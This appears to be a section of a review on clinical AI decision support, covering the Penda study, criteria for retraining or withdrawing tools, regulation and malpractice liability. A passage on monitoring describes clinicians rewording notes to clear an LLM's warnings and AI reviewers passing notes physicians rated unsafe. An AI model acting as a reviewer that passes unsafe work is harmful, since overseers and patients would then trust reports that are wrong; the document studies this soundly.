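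The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool and ran it in shadow mode for the others. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

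OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care.

Penda's main measure of use was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's final response was still red in at least one category. At first this share was 35% to 40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found that most were good. They then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the introductory month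 and 13% afterwards.

The improvement can't all be credited to coaching, because Penda also improved the tool's instructions and fixed a fault that had delayed its responses during the introductory month. No group received the improved software without the coaching. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved also slipped back towards the end of the study.

A lower left-in-red rate isn't quite the same as less misuse, because some red warnings were wrong. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, by the colour of the tool's final response.

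| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

For treatment, a red response was a useful warning, but the physicians found no significant error in about a third of the visits left in red. In some of those visits, the clinician was probably right to reject the advice. For the choice of tests, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error. A clinic that pushed the left-in-red rate towards zero would be asking its staff to follow the tool even when it was wrong.

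Agweyu and colleagues later ran a randomised trial in the same network, between April and July 2025, without extra incentives to use the tool. The trial found no clear benefit for patients. Clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. This fits the idea that Penda's coaching had mattered, but the two studies measured responses differently and neither tested coaching on its own.

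Penda is unusual in having measured clinicians' responses. The review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, October 2026) found 11 studies that compared such systems with usual care or with decision support that didn't use AI. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI's advice or overrode it. So when a tool failed to help patients, readers couldn't tell whether its advice was poor or clinicians had ignored it. Only two studies specified their safety outcomes in advance.

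Naye and colleagues ended their search in June 2025 and excluded preprints, so they missed both Penda's study and the later trial. All 11 studies they included came from high-income countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a broader review, also found little direct evidence about how to monitor tools once they are in use. Most recommendations on monitoring therefore rest on reasoning, without proof that monitoring protects patients.

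### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

A hospital should decide before launch which results would make it act, because afterwards it will have money and reputations invested in the tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends naming a clinical owner, keeping a log of versions and setting the criteria for acting in advance. The hospital should also reassess the tool when there is a new version, new equipment or a change in the patient population, even if nothing has gone wrong.

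The right response depends on the cause:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A few clinicians accept errors that their colleagues reject | Inexperience or misunderstanding | Retrain them and give them a colleague to ask |
| Most clinicians make the same mistake | A confusing display or a poor fit with the work | Redesign the tool and repeat the simulation |
| Alerts increase but useful actions don't | A threshold set too low | Adjust or remove alerts |
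| Advice gets worse after an update or in one patient group | Changed software or data | Restore the old version or stop using the tool for that group |
| Clinicians make better decisions without the tool | Errors that outweigh the corrections | Withdraw it |

A numerical threshold has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a hospital plans to redesign a tool if clinicians accept more than 30% of wrong advice. If they accept 10 of 50 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 33%, and if they accept 20 of 50, it extends down to 28%. Either result leaves it uncertain whether the true rate is above the threshold. The hospital should decide in advance what to do in such cases. It might restrict the tool to low-risk decisions while it tests more cases. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at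 least one in a year is 46%.

Some errors are so dangerous that a hospital should act without waiting for more cases. If the tool recommends a tenfold overdose and a nurse catches it by luck, the hospital should suspend that function until it understands what caused the error. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, the staff who oversee a system need both the authority and the technical means to switch it off. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the hospital needs a safe way of working without the tool, and that staff may need retraining to work that way.

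### Surveillance, gaming and workload

A log detailed enough to detect misuse also shows how fast each doctor works and how often they change their mind. Staff may reasonably object, especially if managers use the figures in disciplinary cases. Doctors who fear the log might accept the tool's recommendations just to look compliant, or use a chatbot on a personal phone instead.

Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend collecting only necessary data, storing names separately, restricting access by role and limiting how long the hospital keeps the records. A hospital could also let clinicians see their own results while managers see only totals for each ward. Managers would then find it harder to identify the few clinicians who need help, so the hospital would need an agreed exception for cases of serious danger.

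Clinicians can also improve a measure without improving care. At Penda, a clinician could sometimes have cleared a red warning by rewording the note. Korom and colleagues had both physicians and GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% in the physicians' ratings and by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, since a language model also assessed the notes during the visits. Random expert review is harder to game, provided that clinicians don't know which cases the reviewers will choose.

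At ten minutes a case, that review takes one reviewer 33 hours for 200 cases. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 50 errors, and reviewing them would take more than 800 hours.

A hospital could give this work to another AI model, but a model can agree with clinicians on most notes and still be useless as a reviewer. At Penda, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues show why such agreement can mislead. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a model that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 of them and misses all five. They cite an evaluation of a children's decision-support system in which AI reviewers passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

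An AI reviewer could still help choose which cases experts see first, as long as the experts also check a random sample of the cases it passed. Hospitals that use the same version of a tool could pool their reviews of its errors, although each would need to measure how its own staff respond to those errors.

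## What do law and liability require of clinicians, hospitals and developers?

Regulators decide which decision-support tools developers must submit for review, and courts decide who pays when a tool contributes to harm. Both often ask whether the clinician could have checked the tool's advice and made their own decision.

### Which software escapes device regulation in the US

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

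1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it.

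Under the first criterion, every image-reading aid is a device. For many other recommenders, the fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full text of the guidance, which recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it uses and how they validated it. The guidance also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

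The criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes available. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians review anything, although under the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests. A product could therefore meet the criterion even if its users routinely over-rely on it. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment could open a drug handbook with one click and still followed most of the false alerts.

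Language models make the review harder. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that a physician can quickly confirm that a cited passage exists. Judging whether the model interpreted the study correctly takes longer, and judging whether its conclusion suits the patient may mean redoing the reasoning. The model's explanation may not help, because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

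The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts as an example of software that can stay outside device regulation, provided they meet the fourth criterion, which requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record, however, is a device.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA previously treated software as a device if it gave only one recommendation. Under the new guidance, the agency will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the software may still legally be a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for devices, including review before sale.

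The guidance gives examples of such software, along with small changes that would bring each product back under oversight:

| The FDA intends to leave alone | The FDA intends to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
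| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image |

According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The antibiotic example suggests a generous reading, since several antibiotics are often suitable for the same infection.

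Law firms disagree about the second change, which concerns automation bias and time pressure. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) both say that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias. Sheppard Mullin concludes that developers can now offer more kinds of software without it counting as a device. But Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that the FDA moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth.

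The guidance supports Cooley. Its section on the fourth criterion defines automation bias, describes errors of commission and omission, and says the bias increases when users lack time to consider other information. It also says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice.

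Since software must meet all four criteria, failing the fourth has the same result as failing the third. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) therefore concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software hasn't changed. Some of the confusion may come from the first version, published on 6 January, which still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The FDA deleted a leftover reference on 29 January, but several of its examples still cite the third and fourth criteria together.

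Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the examples, a prediction for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical, but an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant doesn't.

### Is the looser rule a good idea?

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. They can also be defended on safety grounds. The old rule gave developers a reason to display several options even when only one made sense, and lists of options didn't protect doctors from bad advice in the experiments by Spitzer and Sivaraman.

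The main argument against the change is that a developer can decide for itself that only one option is appropriate, and the FDA may not examine that judgement until something goes wrong. Monitoring after launch therefore matters more, but incident reports contain little information about misuse. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

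The FDA also issued the guidance without first asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter suggest opponents might challenge it in court for that reason, though the lack of consultation could also mean the changes are smaller than the announcement implied.

The law firm Cooley has the opposite complaint, that the FDA kept its concern about automation bias. It objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That citation is thin, but clinical experiments have since given good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, and weaker evidence that time pressure makes this worse. The FDA could argue more simply that even an unbiased doctor can't read a validation study with two minutes to choose a treatment. Classifying a tool for urgent decisions as a device doesn't ban it, but makes its developer meet the FDA's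 requirements.

### Transparency in American health records

A separate federal rule covers some tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. From January 2025, it required developers of certified electronic health records to make 31 items available about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and the uses its developer warns against. A doctor could check, for example, whether there was any evidence for using an adult score in teenagers.

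The rule doesn't require anyone to read the information, and it doesn't impose the same duty on a company that sells a tool directly to a hospital. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the rule's requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate. A hospital that wants the information would be safer asking for it in the purchase contract.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the developer and the hospital. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Most AI recommenders are high-risk under this rule, because EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

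The Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It also specifically requires that the design enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to act on.

Hospitals are "deployers" under the Act. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital controls the system's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell the developer about risks. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed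 presents a serious risk, it must suspend use.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. For uses that the Act lists separately, it postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those uses include triage of emergency patients, so developers of triage tools may have less time.

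The duty concerning automation bias could be weak in practice. A developer might try to satisfy it with a sentence in the manual, and knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The physicians in Qazi's trial were still susceptible to wrong advice despite their training in AI. The hospital's duty to give overseers time and authority may achieve more, because a clinician who knows that a recommendation could be wrong still needs a chance to check it.

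### Clinical safety standards in England

England has two mandatory standards for health software used in the National Health Service, one for manufacturers (DCB0129) and one for the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. It must also keep a hazard log and produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough to use.

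The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so a drug-alert system that the FDA doesn't regulate would still need a safety case in an English hospital. The hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's analysis alone, because its own settings and staffing may create new hazards. For example, a hospital that turns on every optional alert would have to consider whether doctors will stop reading them. The standards' value depends on how seriously each organisation does this work, since an organisation can keep a long hazard log without anyone changing the software.

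### Who answers for harm?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American authorities that license and discipline doctors. In its 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, the Federation holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. It accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify what they did with that recommendation.

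That is reasonable when a doctor could have caught the error by rereading the chart. It is harder to defend if the hospital requires the tool and the doctor can't see that its recommendation rests on an outdated diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, uses a similar example to argue for legal protection.

In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Where an organisation requires clinicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants organisations such as hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that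 a framework the AMA published in October also targets contract terms that shift a vendor's liability to its customers.

The AMA has an obvious interest in this proposal, but developers also have an interest in the present arrangement. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Saying that the doctor decides may therefore protect a developer in court, and it can also help keep the developer's software outside device regulation.

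The same statement could weaken the AMA's shield. If the instructions tell doctors to review every recommendation independently, a doctor who accepted a wrong one without checking hasn't used the product as intended. The shield would then not cover ordinary over-reliance, unless the law also took into account whether a competent doctor would have had the time and information to check. But a broader shield would give doctors less legal reason to check recommendations.

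European patients will find it easier to seek compensation from software developers. The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which could be difficult if the software worked as designed and a doctor misread its output.

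### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

American courts have decided few cases on this question, so researchers have turned to simulated ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one for missing bleeding in a patient's brain and the other for missing lung cancer in a patient who later died.

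The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share rose about 17 percentage points, to 72.9%, when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed, but fell only about six points, to 50%, when the AI had missed it too. In the lung case, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

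Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. If the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "clear" results were wrong lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third. If the AI had flagged the abnormality, learning its error rate also made participants less likely to side with the patient. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. This explains the leniency better when the radiologist contradicted the AI than when the two agreed. When they agreed, jurors who hear that the AI rarely overlooks a bleed may conclude that this one was hard to see.

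The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects whom participants side with. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read a version of the brain case in which the AI had flagged the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

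The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the clinician formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so either could explain this effect. Either way, jurors may favor clinicians who follow a workflow that does little for patients, since answering first didn't clearly improve accuracy in the experiments by Xu and Everett. The second reading also takes time that a busy department may not have.

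These results are better evidence of which way jurors lean than of how a trial would end. Participants read a short summary and answered a question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A real jury hears opposing experts, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates as a group. It must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury, whereas the researchers told participants that it did. Doctors win most malpractice trials in the US, so 72.9% is not a good estimate of a radiologist's chance of losing.

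Most claims settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors' opinions could still matter in these settlements, because lawyers consider how a jury might react when they decide what to offer.

### Defensive acceptance

Doctors who expect to be blamed for contradicting an AI may protect themselves by following its advice. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, says of radiologists' position, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you".

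Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and the radiologist is right about 95 of them. Overruling every flag would spare 95 patients an unnecessary follow-up but miss five real abnormalities. Only those five could lead to a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, and in each the record would include the AI's correct warning. The jury wouldn't hear about the other 95. Ordering a follow-up for all 100 would avoid that risk, and few patients sue over an extra scan.

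For a suspected brain bleed, following up all 100 might be good medicine, since missing five could leave several people disabled. But if the AI had flagged small shadows in the lung and each follow-up meant a biopsy, the harm to the 95 could outweigh the benefit to the five. The legal incentive to follow up would be much the same in both cases. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

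Telling the jury the AI's error rate would correct some of the imbalance. The most useful figure would be how often the AI was wrong when this radiologist disagreed with it, which here is 95%. Its error rate across all flags would probably be lower, because those include obvious abnormalities that the radiologist also saw. A hospital could calculate the rate for disagreements by reviewing a sample of them, although a judge might not admit it as evidence.

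Defensive acceptance doesn't always hurt patients. When a system is much more accurate than the doctor, patients benefit if the doctor defers to it, even out of fear. The danger is greater when a tool is often wrong or has become less accurate since the hospital bought it, because fear of a lawsuit could keep doctors following advice they rightly doubt.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The results suggested that physicians who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. Together with Bernstein's results, this gives doctors a legal reason to accept an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong.

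It is unclear how many doctors act on that reason. The experiments measured potential jurors' opinions, not whether radiologists change their decisions. Doctors override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts, even though the software records each override and a patient's lawyer could ask for the log. Fear of liability evidently doesn't make them accept every recommendation. It may have more influence when alerts are rare, the possible injury is severe, and the AI's finding stays in the chart beside the doctor's own.
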